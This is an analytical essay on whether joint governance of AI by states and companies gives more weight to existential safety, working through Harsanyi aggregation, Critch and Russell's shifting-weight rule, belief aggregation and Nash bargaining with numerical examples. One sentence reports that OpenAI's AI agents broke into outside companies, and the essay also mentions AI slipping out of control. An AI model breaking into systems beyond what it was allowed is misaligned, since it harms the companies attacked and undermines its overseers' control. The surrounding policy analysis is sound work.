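# Can Shared Governance of AI Protect Existential Safety When Each Party Has Its Own Goals?

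## The argument for deciding together

Under shared governance of artificial intelligence (AI), several parties oversee the technology by exchanging reliable information and commitments, or by deciding together. A party is a state, a company or any other group that takes part in a decision or has to live with the result. People favour shared governance for several reasons, including fairness and existential safety, which is the protection of humanity from extinction or a comparably final catastrophe. The parties want different things from AI, but nearly all of them want humanity to survive, so a decision that reflects all their goals should give survival more weight than one that reflects a single party's goals.

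Suppose a company has built an AI system that it expects to earn several billion dollars a year. Its engineers estimate a one in a thousand chance that the system, once released, will slip out of control and do damage from which humanity never recovers. The directors would much rather humanity survived, but their shareholders would collect nearly all of the money, and the directors judge the gamble worth it. Now suppose a foreign government gets a say in the release. Its citizens would die with everyone else but would see almost none of the revenue, so the government has very little reason to accept the same risk. If the decision reflects what both parties want, it will give more weight to the danger than the company would alone, because both parties want to avoid the catastrophe but only the company has much to gain from the release.

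The company and the government are fictional, though people in the industry describe a similar temptation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, on how a prize of "literally trillions of dollars per year" makes any restraint hard. Anthropic thinks AI might be among the most dangerous technologies in history but builds it anyway, which a company statement quoted by Lawfare calls "a calculated bet". Its stated reason is that powerful AI may be coming regardless, and that it is better to have safety-minded companies in front. So a developer may accept a risk because it believes others will build the technology anyway, as well as for the money.

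Critch and Krueger (2020) present the case for deciding together in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of twenty-nine research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction.

### What everyone wants and what only some want

A shared objective is an outcome that every party wants, such as survival. A parochial objective is one that only one party or a few want, such as profit for a particular company or military advantage for a particular state. A party's weight is how much its interests count in a joint decision, relative to the other parties' interests. A shared objective has the combined weight of all the parties, while a parochial one has only the weight of those who want it.

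Definitions of "existential safety" vary in breadth, and the choice of definition affects the argument. Critch and Krueger use the term to mean only the prevention of human extinction. In a later overview of research areas, Critch broadened it to cover risks from AI "comparable to or greater than human extinction" in moral significance, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) adopts that wording. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) is similarly broad, covering any catastrophe that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential.

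The wider reading includes disasters that most people would want covered, but it weakens the argument. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch explained that people argue much more about what is as bad as extinction than about what extinction is. One of his disputed cases is a totalitarian regime that lasts forever. The regime's founders would presumably not see it as a catastrophe, so preventing it would not be a shared objective if they took part in the decision. The argument for deciding together is therefore strongest for outcomes in which everyone dies.

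Humanity's survival can require shared decisions even if nearly everyone wants it, because safety is a public good, a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it. A company that delays a product to make it safer bears the cost of the delay but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, including its competitors. Critch and Krueger quote a 2007 paper by Matheny, *Reducing the risk of human extinction*, which classes extinction risks as "market failures" because individuals who invest in reducing them get no perceptible benefit in return. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch compares the problem to air pollution. Alice's pollution harms everybody, including her, but she can sincerely want clean air and still drive every day, because driving gets her to work on time and her own share of the harm is tiny.

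AI developers describe their position in much the same way. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories said that no lab could accept the disadvantage of slowing down alone. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called pacing "in everyone's interest". In a prisoner's dilemma, all do better if all hold back, but each does worse by holding back alone. The claim that no lab can slow down alone deserves some doubt, since Altman also said that OpenAI had paused its own training after its AI agents broke into outside companies. A developer can evidently pause by itself for a while, but it cannot make the others pause, and a long pause lets them get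 ahead.

### Counting public safety twice

Critch and Krueger consider why several institutions using a powerful new AI capability might want to govern it together. The institutions might want to ensure fair representation for diverse views, pool their knowledge, or give "sufficient weight" to objectives that interest all of them, such as existential safety, relative to objectives that interest only one.

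A committee drawn from several institutions is less likely to take a terrible risk by accident, because one member may know something the others have missed. This can help even when all the members want the same thing. The committee is also less likely to take such a risk on purpose, because members who gain nothing from it have a say, which can help even when everyone knows the same facts. Anthropic's bet shows why the distinction matters. If the company has misjudged what its rivals would do, better information might change its mind, but giving more weight to other people's interests would not correct the forecast.

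Later in the same work, Critch and Krueger consider two groups with somewhat different beliefs and values, each willing to expose the public to certain risks for its own ends. One of them might accept some risk of extinction to further a political agenda it thinks important. A disaster would hurt both groups, so public safety is "doubly represented" when both help govern the system, and one might expect this to be somewhat safer than involving only one. The groups could be states, companies or other common interest groups, and they need not own the system. Critch and Krueger still want the governing group to be able to take risks that its members broadly agree on.

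Critch gave the Future of Life Institute a livelier version of this argument. A committee must decide whether to deploy a powerful AI system that carries some risk to society. One member thinks the risk is worth taking for anti-ageing research. Another cares little about ageing but would take the risk for space travel. They cannot agree, so perhaps the committee waits until it can proceed with less danger. On Critch's account, the members' individual appetites for risk average out, but the wish to avoid extinction remains because every member has it.

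The outcome in this story depends partly on weight and partly on deadlock, since two people who want different things block each other. Deadlock protects the public only when doing nothing is the safe choice, and sometimes it isn't. Critch and Krueger discuss systems whose main purpose would be to protect humanity, for instance by warning human authorities that some group may soon be able to build a destructive technology easily. If the pressure to include many countries in governing such a system is too hard to resolve, the system may never exist, which could mean a considerable loss of existential safety. The two committee members could also end their deadlock with a trade, in which the anti-ageing enthusiast backs the space programme and the space enthusiast backs the anti-ageing research. The committee would then take both risks.

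Much also depends on who the second party is. If the company in the opening example brings in an investor who will take half of the profit, both parties care about profit as well as safety, so safety has no more weight relative to profit than before. Adding a second party increases that relative weight only to the extent that the new party shares the danger without sharing the profit.

Most of these examples feature a committee, but Critch and Krueger define collaborative governance more loosely. Collaboration in the oversight of AI is, for them, the exchange of reliable information and commitments between stakeholders, and collaborative governance is collaboration of that sort in the legal governance of the technology. Two governments that send each other accident reports, and that each promise to forbid systems above some level of capability, would seem to qualify even though each still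 takes its own decisions. This is much wider than joint voting, and the argument from weight fits the wide definition less well than the argument from pooled knowledge does. Accident reports spread knowledge without any joint decision. The other government's interests gain weight only if something gives them a hold on the decision, such as a promise that each side keeps because the other keeps its own. (Critch and Krueger also hope that parties able to share control of one system will feel less pressure to race for their own, which is a separate benefit.)

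### How joint oversight can go wrong

Critch and Krueger list several ways collaboration can do harm, and they do not claim that it is always safer. Institutions that come to depend on one another are fragile, since the failure of one can bring down another. Their operations can also interfere with each other in unexpected ways and produce errors. Careful design might limit both problems. Two other harms, collusion and groupthink, bear more directly on the argument for deciding together.

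Collusion here means that the collaborating institutions gain too much power relative to other institutions or the public, which antitrust law exists to prevent. A committee of AI companies might be quite good at avoiding extinction, because its members would die too, but it might also agree on high prices at the expense of outsiders. Considering the members' combined interests protects outsiders only where they share those interests.

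In groupthink, members of a group warp their beliefs to match the prevailing consensus. This undermines the pooling of knowledge, because ten people who have talked one another into the same view may know little more than one of them did. Critch and Krueger think that collaboration between institutions could either reduce groupthink or worsen it. It might expose the people in each institution to outside views, or the institutions might begin to see themselves as a single large group.

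Adding parties can also make coordination harder and spread responsibility so that nobody acts on a problem everybody knows about. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch illustrated this danger with a medical appointment that ends in a big bill because nobody had cleared the visit with the insurer. The doctor, the office's insurance specialist or the patient could have noticed. None of them wanted the patient to go without care, and no one in particular was responsible for the failure. Critch expects an existential catastrophe to come about in the same way, through failures between companies, industries or states that are nobody's job to prevent. He supports this forecast with an analogy rather than evidence. If he is right, though, it is a problem for the argument from weight, because even when everyone on a committee wants safety, each member can assume that somebody else is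 taking care of it.

Critch and Krueger leave open how these dangers compare with the benefits. They call the question of when collaborative governance works better than independent governance "daunting" and place it beyond the scope of their work. They give no model or data to support the claim that a second party makes a decision safer. They look for lessons in studies of disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and in organisations with strong safety records in hazardous work, including two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and the American air traffic control system. Those records are useful for learning how to run a dangerous system carefully. But a carrier has one chain of command, so we can learn little from its record about rivals who have to reach agreement.

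### Whether safety gains, and who sets the weights

So the argument is a conjecture. Testing it means answering two questions that are easy to confuse: whether sharing a decision gives safety more weight, and who sets the weights.

Critch and Krueger allow the parties to have different levels of authority. They compare an AI system that serves a committee to a chief executive who keeps in mind how much each shareholder has invested. They also suggest that two rival AI teams might combine on terms that give slightly more influence to whichever would probably have won the race. Such terms make sense as a way to get rivals to agree, because the stronger team gives up more by joining. They are less reassuring for safety, because the leading team may well have the most to gain from taking the risk. If the government in the opening example has a hundredth of the company's weight, the danger counts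 for barely more than it would if the company decided alone.

How equally the parties share power does not settle whether deciding together improves safety. It could improve safety somewhat even if the strongest party dictates how much each party's goals count, because that party also wants to survive and the weaker parties add a little more weight to survival. It could also add nothing to safety among perfectly equal parties, if all of them profit from the same risk.

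A mathematical model can show what follows from assumed aims and weights, and which assumption the result depends on, but not whether any real government has those aims. In an experiment, a researcher can change the voting rule and hold everything else fixed, with real people and real money, but the participants risk only small sums, not their survival. Surveys record what people say they want, which may differ from what they would choose if they had to give something up for it. Treaties, company boards and agreements among AI developers involve the actual parties and serious stakes, but there are few of them and they differ from one another in many ways. They also can't include a case in which joint governance failed to prevent extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

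## How weighting several parties' interests changes the value placed on safety

Part of the argument for deciding together is that when a decision adds up several parties' interests, the interests they share gain weight relative to the rest. Most later work on adding up interests in this way builds on a theorem that Harsanyi (1955) proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

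### Harsanyi's theorem

A utility is a number that measures how much a party wants an outcome. A party's expected utility is the average of those numbers over all possible outcomes, with likelier outcomes counting for more. A party that maximises expected utility prefers a coin flip between utilities of 0 and 30 to a certain utility of 10, because the flip is worth 15 on average.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the theorem's conditions. Every party ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does the group as a whole. The group also respects unanimity: if every party thinks gamble A at least as good as gamble B, the group does too, and if at least one of them thinks A strictly better, the group prefers A. When all of this holds, the group must be ranking gambles by a weighted sum of the parties' utilities,

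$$W = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n,$$

where $U_i$ is party $i$'s utility and $w_i$ is a positive number, the party's weight.

The group has to add its members' utilities because multiplying them can give the group a preference that none of its members has, which a weighted sum never does. Suppose one outcome gives two parties utilities of 4 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 4. A coin flip between these outcomes is worth 2 to each party, the same as a third outcome that gives each of them 2 for certain, so neither party prefers one option to the other. But if the group multiplied utilities, it would value the flip at 0, since both products are 0, and the certain outcome at 4, so it would prefer the certain outcome.

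*Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Harsanyi's original theorem lets some people count for more than others, and that equal weights require a further assumption. In practice, the weights mostly come from bargaining power and from what each party could do by walking away. Greaves explains that utilities also have no natural unit. Doubling all of a party's utilities leaves its preferences unchanged but makes it count twice as much in the sum, so "equal weights" means nothing until somebody fixes a common scale. One option, which *Bayesian social aggregation (2024)* credits to Brandl, is to rescale each party's utilities to run from 0 to 1.

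Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the theorem justifies utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities might not measure well-being. That dispute matters less here, because $W$ only has to describe what a group of states or companies has agreed to pursue. A bigger worry is that no real committee respects unanimity perfectly, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation (2025)* proves that if a group violates unanimity only slightly, its objective stays close to a weighted sum.

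### A shared goal keeps its full coefficient

Now suppose that each party cares about survival and about one parochial goal of its own. Let $S$ stand for survival and $P_i$ for party $i$'s parochial goal, and let $s$ and $p$ be how much a party cares about each. Party $i$'s utility is then

$$U_i = sS + pP_i.$$

If the weights sum to 1, the joint objective is

$$W = \sum_i w_i(sS + pP_i) = sS + \sum_i w_i\,p\,P_i.$$

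The parties' weighted survival terms add up to $sS$ whatever the weights are, but party 1's parochial goal has a coefficient of only $w_1p$, which is smaller than $p$ unless party 1 has all the weight. With two equally weighted parties, survival counts for twice as much relative to either party's parochial goal as it did when that party decided alone, and with ten it counts for ten times as much.

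In this model, survival gains relative weight only because the weight on each party's parochial goal shrinks. If all the parties have the same "parochial" goal, so that $P_i = P$, the terms add back up to $pP$ and survival gains no relative weight.

### A project with a 10% risk

The numbers in the following example are invented. A project gives party 1 a gain of 15, which it collects as soon as the project starts. The project also carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe that costs each party 100, so each party's expected loss is 10. (A catastrophe that costs 10,000 and has a one in a thousand chance would give the same expected loss.)

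Party 1 nets $15 - 10 = +5$ and would go ahead if it decided alone. Party 2 gains nothing and nets $-10$. With equal weights the joint value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-10) = -2.5,$$

so the project stops. If party 1 has weight $w$, the joint value is $5w - 10(1-w) = 15w - 10$, which is positive once $w$ exceeds 2/3. If both parties gain 15, each nets $+5$, and the project goes ahead under any weights.

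Party 1's utility runs from $-85$ to $+15$ here and party 2's from $-100$ to 0, so each covers a range of exactly 100. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 therefore leaves equal weights equal, and the project still stops.

The same sum gives the highest risk that the parties will jointly accept for this gain. Party 1 alone would accept any risk below 15%. If only Party 1 profits, the limit falls to 7.5% with two equally weighted parties and to 1.5% with ten. The limit is proportional to the weight of the party that profits, so a developer that gives up a tenth of its say to outsiders lowers the limit by about a tenth.

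The joint value is a weighted average of the parties' own net values, so a shared decision can never be more cautious than the most cautious party's own decision. Whether sharing makes a decision safer therefore depends on who would otherwise have made it. Suppose party 2 controls the project and would never launch it. If it gives party 1 half the weight in the decision and the gain is 25 instead of 15, party 1 nets $+15$ and the joint value is $+2.5$, so sharing the decision causes the launch. The usual worry about AI is a developer that profits and decides alone, and sharing does help in that case. But a cautious government or laboratory that takes on a bolder partner may run risks it would have refused alone.

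### When survival gains weight

How much a joint decision adds to safety depends mostly on the share of the weight held by parties that profit from the risk. Suppose ten parties have equal weight, and each gains either 15 or nothing from the project. If six gain, the joint value is $9 - 10 = -1$ and the project stops. If seven gain, the joint value is $+0.5$ and the project goes ahead, although three parties get nothing in return for the danger. In this example, the project goes ahead whenever the parties that gain hold more than two-thirds of the weight, whether that weight is split evenly among several parties or held by one.

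Parochial goals that favour different risks are much less dangerous, even if the parties trade support as the anti-ageing and space enthusiasts might. Suppose party 2 also has a project, with a gain of 15 and a separate 10% risk. If both projects go ahead, each party gains 15 but faces a 19% chance of losing 100, so it is about 4 worse off than if neither did. Parties that judge the risks correctly will therefore agree to such a swap only when the danger is a good deal smaller.

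The sum also has to include the people who would bear the risk without profiting from it. An investor who shares the profit can't stand in for them. If party 1 decides with an investor who also gains 15, the joint value is $+5$, compared with $-2.5$ when party 1 decides with party 2.

So far every party has cared equally about survival. If they differ, the coefficient on survival becomes the weighted average $\sum_i w_i s_i$, and a party that cares less than the others lowers it. Suppose party 2 values its loss from the catastrophe at 20 instead of 100, perhaps because its leaders expect to lose power soon anyway. Party 2 then nets $-2$ and still opposes the project, but the joint value with equal weights is $+1.5$, so its opposition is too weak to stop the project.

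Parties can also care equally about the same things but at different dates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example of procrastination in which an agent has two goals, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, but its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value per day. If the agent adds the two goals, playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever 3.00, and playing for one day before working forever 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it repeats the calculation, gets the same answer and plays again. By choosing the highest-valued plan each day, it ends up playing forever and gets 1.00, the lowest of the three values.

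Suppose "play" means releasing products and "work" means safety research, and that an impatient company supplies one goal and a patient government the other. A joint body that gives these goals fixed weights might then put off the safety research every year while sincerely planning to start it the next. Pitis proves that no fixed way of combining such goals avoids the problem in general, and shows that it goes away if the agent keeps track of what it has already done. This suggests that a treaty or board could set a written date for the safety work and not reopen the question each year.

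### When the parties disagree about the danger

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001) call this assumption rather restrictive, since people who all want peace and prosperity still disagree about how to get them. People who all want to survive similarly disagree about the risk from AI.

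In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what happens to the weighted sum of the parties' interests when their beliefs differ. Two or more parties build or hire an agent, such as a robot, a company or an AI system, to act for them. They fix its policy in advance, specifying what it will do after every possible series of observations. The parties look for a Pareto-optimal policy, one that no change could improve for one party without making another worse off. This is a weak standard. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a policy that serves one party and ignores the other meets it.

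Critch and Russell first show that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises

$$w_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1] + w_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2]$$

for some weights, where $\mathbb{E}_1$ is an expectation that uses party 1's beliefs and $\mathbb{E}_2$ one that uses party 2's. The reason is geometric. The parties can always choose between two policies by a lottery, so if we plot the pairs of expected utilities that they can reach, the points fill a shape with no dents. Every point on the outer edge of such a shape is the best one for some choice of weights.

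Differing beliefs already weaken the earlier result. Survival keeps its coefficient $s$, but the chance of survival in the sum is now $w_1\mathbb{E}_1[S] + w_2\mathbb{E}_2[S]$, an average of the parties' estimates in which powerful parties count for more. In the running example, suppose party 1 thinks the risk is 1% while party 2 still thinks it is 10%. By their own estimates, party 1 nets $+14$ and party 2 nets $-10$. Equal weights give $+2$, so the project goes ahead. The survival term now depends on who has the weight, which it didn't under shared beliefs.

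Critch and Russell use a cake to illustrate the more surprising part of the theorem, which concerns what the agent does as evidence comes in. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. A robot will look at the cake and then divide it between them. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$.

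Both prefer the second policy, which is a bet. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum after it sees the cake cannot carry out this policy, because the colour doesn't affect what it should do. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake. Outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the same person.

To settle the bet, the robot has to change the weights. By the theorem, a Pareto-optimal policy gives party $i$, after a series of observations, a weight proportional to

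$$w_i \times (\text{the probability that party } i \text{ had assigned to those observations}).$$

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out red. Alice had given this a 90% chance and Bob 10%, so their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake is now worth $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth 3, so the robot gives it to Alice. Whoever predicts better gets more of what they want. The robot uses each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party. If the parties have the same beliefs, they predict everything equally well, so the weights never change and the method reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

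The weights shift the way a rational person's beliefs do in response to evidence. In Critch's odd interpretation, the agent behaves as if it were unsure which party is right about the world, and as if whichever party is right about the world were also right about what to aim for. No one has to believe this, because the behavior follows from both parties wanting to bet on their own predictions.

### Ten safe years

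Suppose an optimist and a pessimist start with equal weight in a Pareto-optimal policy for controlling powerful AI. The optimist expects a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and the pessimist expects 10%, so they give a safe year a 99% and a 90% chance. Each safe year therefore multiplies the optimist's weight relative to the pessimist's by $0.99/0.90 = 1.1$. After ten safe years, that ratio is $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, which gives the optimist about 72% of the total weight and the pessimist 28%.

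This is enough to change decisions. Suppose the optimist proposes a project that would bring it a gain of 6. The optimist again puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the pessimist puts it at 10%, and each loses 100 if the catastrophe happens. The optimist then expects a net $+5$ and the pessimist $-10$, as in the running example, so the project fails at equal weights with a joint value of $-2.5$. It passes once the optimist's weight exceeds 2/3, which happens after eight safe years.

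Yet ten safe years are fairly weak evidence, since the pessimist would have given them a 35% chance. A catastrophe would count ten to one in the pessimist's favour, but nobody would be left whose decisions the new weights could affect. Critch gives a similar example. Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't, so they agree that the machine will favour Alice's values if the Horsemen arrive and Bob's if they don't. Both expect to gain from this deal. But Alice gains only if the world continues after the Horsemen arrive, and the usual story suggests that it would end.

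So the pessimist loses weight in every safe year and can never regain it. If it starts with equal weight, it would do better, by its own beliefs, under an agreement that kept the weights equal forever. It benefits from the policy only if it gets extra weight at the start. Trading later influence for that extra weight can make sense for both sides, because a party that expects disaster soon has less reason to value influence ten years from now. The trade might also improve safety in the early years, but later a party that still thinks the risk is 10% a year has very little say.

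A policy could also respond to warnings short of catastrophe. Suppose the pessimist expects a serious accident in 30% of years and the optimist in 10%. A single accident would then triple the pessimist's weight relative to the optimist's, enough to offset what the pessimist loses over about four years without one. The pessimist could therefore gain weight from a correct prediction and survive to benefit from it, provided that smaller accidents come before a catastrophe and nobody hides them.

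### Whether to accept such a plan

Critch argues that parties must accept the shifting weights, since otherwise they pass up changes to the policy that all of them would welcome. This is right if we judge each party's gain by that party's own beliefs. But Alice and Bob cannot both be right about the cake. Whatever its colour, the bet gives one of them 30 and the other nothing, while splitting the cake would have given them 20 each.

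Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose that a deal should pass an extra test: there must be some single belief about the world under which everyone involved would still want it. The cake bet fails because Alice would want it only if the chance of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3. Other deals pass even though the parties disagree. In one of their examples, a computer scientist is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed but won't risk her own million dollars. An investor gives it a 30% chance and puts up the million in return for half of the profit. The deal makes sense for both at either estimate, because he is willing to bear a risk that she isn't.

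The shifting weights do badly on this test when the parties are only dividing benefits, such as a yearly budget for projects each of them likes. Both parties prefer the shift only because they disagree about the yearly risk. If they shared any single estimate of it, a constant division would already maximise their weighted sum, so every other plan would leave at least one of them worse off.

Some of the change over the ten safe years is still reasonable, because the parties have learned something about the risk. If we treat their two estimates as equally credible at the start, the average estimate of the yearly risk is 5.5%. After ten safe years, the optimist's estimate deserves more credence, and the average falls to about 3.5%. We can use this lower figure without changing either party's weight. The project that brings the optimist 6 then has a joint value of $3 - 3.5 = -0.5$, so it still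 stops. Under Critch and Russell's rule, it has a value of about $+0.8$ and goes ahead. The difference arises entirely because their rule counts the optimist's gain at 72% instead of 50%, and forecasting the danger well is a poor reason to give a party's gains more weight. Parties that share control of something this dangerous would do better to update their estimate of the risk as evidence comes in and keep the weights on their goals fixed.

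The theorem's assumptions give further reasons for caution. Critch and Russell assume common knowledge, meaning that each party knows the policy and the others' beliefs, knows that the others know them, and so on. They also assume that the parties have heard one another out and still disagree. Critch calls this unrealistic when one party has seen things the other hasn't, because the less informed party should then treat the other's view as evidence. AI developers usually know more about their systems than governments do, so the two sides would need to share what they know before betting on any disagreement that remains. Critch suggests that a party might even give up some of its weight in exchange for information.

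Parties may also misreport their beliefs to get a better deal. The policy also has to hold after the bets are settled, when a state whose weight has dropped from 50% to 28% might leave. Critch and Russell's hopes for better contracts depend on the parties being willing to uphold a contract at that point. The theorem covers an agent that carries out its policy whatever the parties later think of it, but Critch and Russell acknowledge that in real life the parties are still around and can interfere.

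### Averaging beliefs and values separately

Economists have also studied how a group can combine both what its members believe and what they want. Gilboa and colleagues describe proofs by Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) that a group cannot combine its members' beliefs into one probability and their values into one utility while also respecting unanimity and avoiding making one member a dictator.

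In the 2001 paper, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler blame the unanimity condition. In their example, two gentlemen agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing and dying at $-5$. A duel is worth it only to someone who is more than five-sixths sure of winning, so both can want to fight only if their beliefs conflict. A group that respects unanimity must also prefer the duel. But if the group averaged their beliefs, it would give each man an even chance of winning and an expected utility of $-2$. Two AI developers could likewise agree to a race because each feels sure of winning it. Economists call this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity".

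That paper's remedy is to require the group to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. A group then satisfies the condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The paper does not fix either set of weights, and the two can differ. For example, a small state with excellent scientists could count heavily in the estimate of the danger and only modestly in the choice of goals. For existential safety, this seems better than Critch and Russell's rule, which uses one set of weights for both. In the later paper on betting, Gilboa and colleagues think this sort of averaging suits decisions that somebody has to make for a whole country, such as those about nuclear power and war. The decision to release an AI system that might kill everyone is surely also of this kind.

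A plain average of the members' estimates can fail to reflect new evidence. If the optimist is certain that the risk is 1% a year and the pessimist is certain that it is 10%, neither changes its mind after ten safe years, and the average stays at 5.5%. To get the 3.5% figure, the group itself has to judge which estimate better predicted those years.

Agreement can also mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* describes "complementary ignorance", in which people agree on a probability only because each lacks information that another has. Two governments might each have seen a different half of the evidence for a flaw in an AI system. If each puts the risk at 1%, a body that averages their estimates will also arrive at 1%, although anyone who saw both halves would be alarmed. Pitis, commenting on a later version of the bet-settling rule by Desai and colleagues, notes that it similarly gives socially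 worse results when the joint agent knows more than the parties do, and takes this as a reason to bring the parties' probabilities together. An inspector with access to the system should correct the parties' estimates rather than settle bets between them.

Recent papers let each member hold a range of probabilities instead of assuming that anyone can put a single number on the risk. Spurious unanimity can still occur. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions (2025)* gives an example in which two politicians accept the same range but reach a consensus for conflicting reasons. The paper then counts agreement only where the members want the same outcomes, which fits a shared objective such as survival. To respect all agreement of that kind, the group has to build its range from every combination of the members' probabilities. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk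 (2026)* recounts an earlier result by Danan and colleagues, who proved in 2016 that under a weaker unanimity condition, the group's range lies within the mixtures of its members' ranges.

A range honestly describes what a divided group knows about AI risk, but it often fails to settle what the group should do. With equal weights, the project that brings the optimist 6 is worth taking if the risk is below 3% and not otherwise. A group whose range runs from 1% to 10% cannot decide on the project, so whether it goes ahead depends on what happens by default.

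## Bargaining power and the option to leave

Each party negotiates knowing its outside option, which is what it can get by leaving the joint arrangement and acting alone. A company that can release its AI system without anyone's permission has a good outside option, and it will turn down any weights that leave it worse off than releasing the system would. Parties therefore rarely choose weights on principle. Even if they all thought equal weights were fair, those that could do better alone would have little reason to stay.

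### Nash's bargaining solution

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for the deal that two rational parties would strike. If party $i$ would get $d_i$ without a deal, the parties choose the outcome that makes

$$(U_1 - d_1)(U_2 - d_2)$$

as large as possible. Each bracket is what one party gains over its outside option. Nash proved that no other formula meets four conditions. The parties never pass up an outcome that is better for both, and parties in identical positions gain equally. The units in which we measure utility make no difference, and the deal stays the same if options that nobody chose disappear. The condition on units removes the need for a common scale, since doubling one party's utilities doubles the product for every outcome and leaves the best one where it was. (The formula multiplies expected utilities, so a coin flip worth 2 to each party scores the same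 as a certain 2 for each, and the earlier objection to multiplying does not apply.)

Suppose two parties can share a benefit of 10 if they agree. If neither gets anything otherwise, the product of their gains is largest when each takes 5. If party 1 could get 4 alone, the product is largest when party 1 takes 7 and party 2 takes 3, so that each gains 3 from the deal. Party 1 gets 2 more because it has an alternative, even though it never uses it. With no alternative of its own, party 1 could also get 7 by making party 2 lose 4 if they fail to agree. OpenAI's staff used the first tactic when they threatened to leave after its board dismissed Altman, and the United States used the second when it threatened tariffs on countries that backed a charge on shipping emissions.

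When the parties can't transfer value directly to each other, Nash's deal also maximises a weighted sum like Harsanyi's, with each party's weight inversely proportional to its gain. A party that hardly needs the deal therefore gets a large weight. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights, and bargaining sets them without any check on whether they are fair.

### Paying a party to stop

In the running example, the project is worth $+5$ to party 1 and $-10$ to party 2. If party 1 can run it alone, these values are the parties' outside options. Stopping gives both parties 0, which is 5 better in total but 5 worse for party 1, so party 1 refuses unless it gets a side payment, which is something of value that one party gives another for its agreement. Party 1 needs at least 5, and party 2 would pay up to 10. Nash's formula picks the midpoint, so party 2 pays 7.5 and the project stops.

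The project stops in this case, but party 2, the cautious party, pays for it. If party 2 had a veto instead, the project would stop without any payment. This pattern is known in economics as the Coase theorem, which says that parties who can bargain freely and pay each other will reach the outcome with the highest total value no matter who starts with the right to decide, and that this right affects only who pays.

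The outcome with the highest total can be unsafe. If party 1's gain is 25, it nets $+15$, and the total for the two parties is $+5$. Party 1 will then go ahead if it can act alone. If it needs party 2's consent, it can buy that consent for 12.5, which leaves each of them 2.5 better off than if the project stopped. If a third party would also lose 10, the total falls to $-5$. A bargain among all three would then stop the project, but the first two have no reason to include the third.

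Side payments also measure each party's interests by what it can pay. Suppose party 2 is a poor country that can raise only 4. Party 1 needs 5 to drop the project, so the project goes ahead, even though party 2 has just as much to lose as before.

Paying for restraint also rewards parties for looking reckless. A developer whose project is worth 8 to it would not run the project, since its own expected loss is 10. But it could claim that the project is worth 15 and collect 7.5 for giving it up. If party 2 suspects a bluff and refuses to pay, a developer whose project really is worth 15 will go ahead. Party 2 will also refuse to pay if it expects the developer to take the money and restart the project next year. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists both problems among the risk factors for groups of AI agents and the people who deal with them: private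 information can lead to deception and conflict, and trouble making credible commitments can block deals that would benefit everyone. Paying in yearly instalments would help with the second problem, as long as somebody can check that the project is still off.

Without side payments, the party that can act alone gets the level of risk it likes best. Suppose party 1 can choose how much risk to run, and at a risk of $r$ per cent it gains $6\sqrt{r}$ while each party loses $r$. Party 1 does best at 9%, where it nets $18 - 9 = 9$ and party 2 loses 9, so it has no reason to agree to a lower risk without compensation. But cutting the risk from 9% to 8% would reduce party 1's net gain by only about 0.03 and party 2's loss by 1. A small concession on trade or access to chips could persuade party 1 to make that cut. With unrestricted payments, the parties would go down to 2.25%, the level with the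 highest total value.

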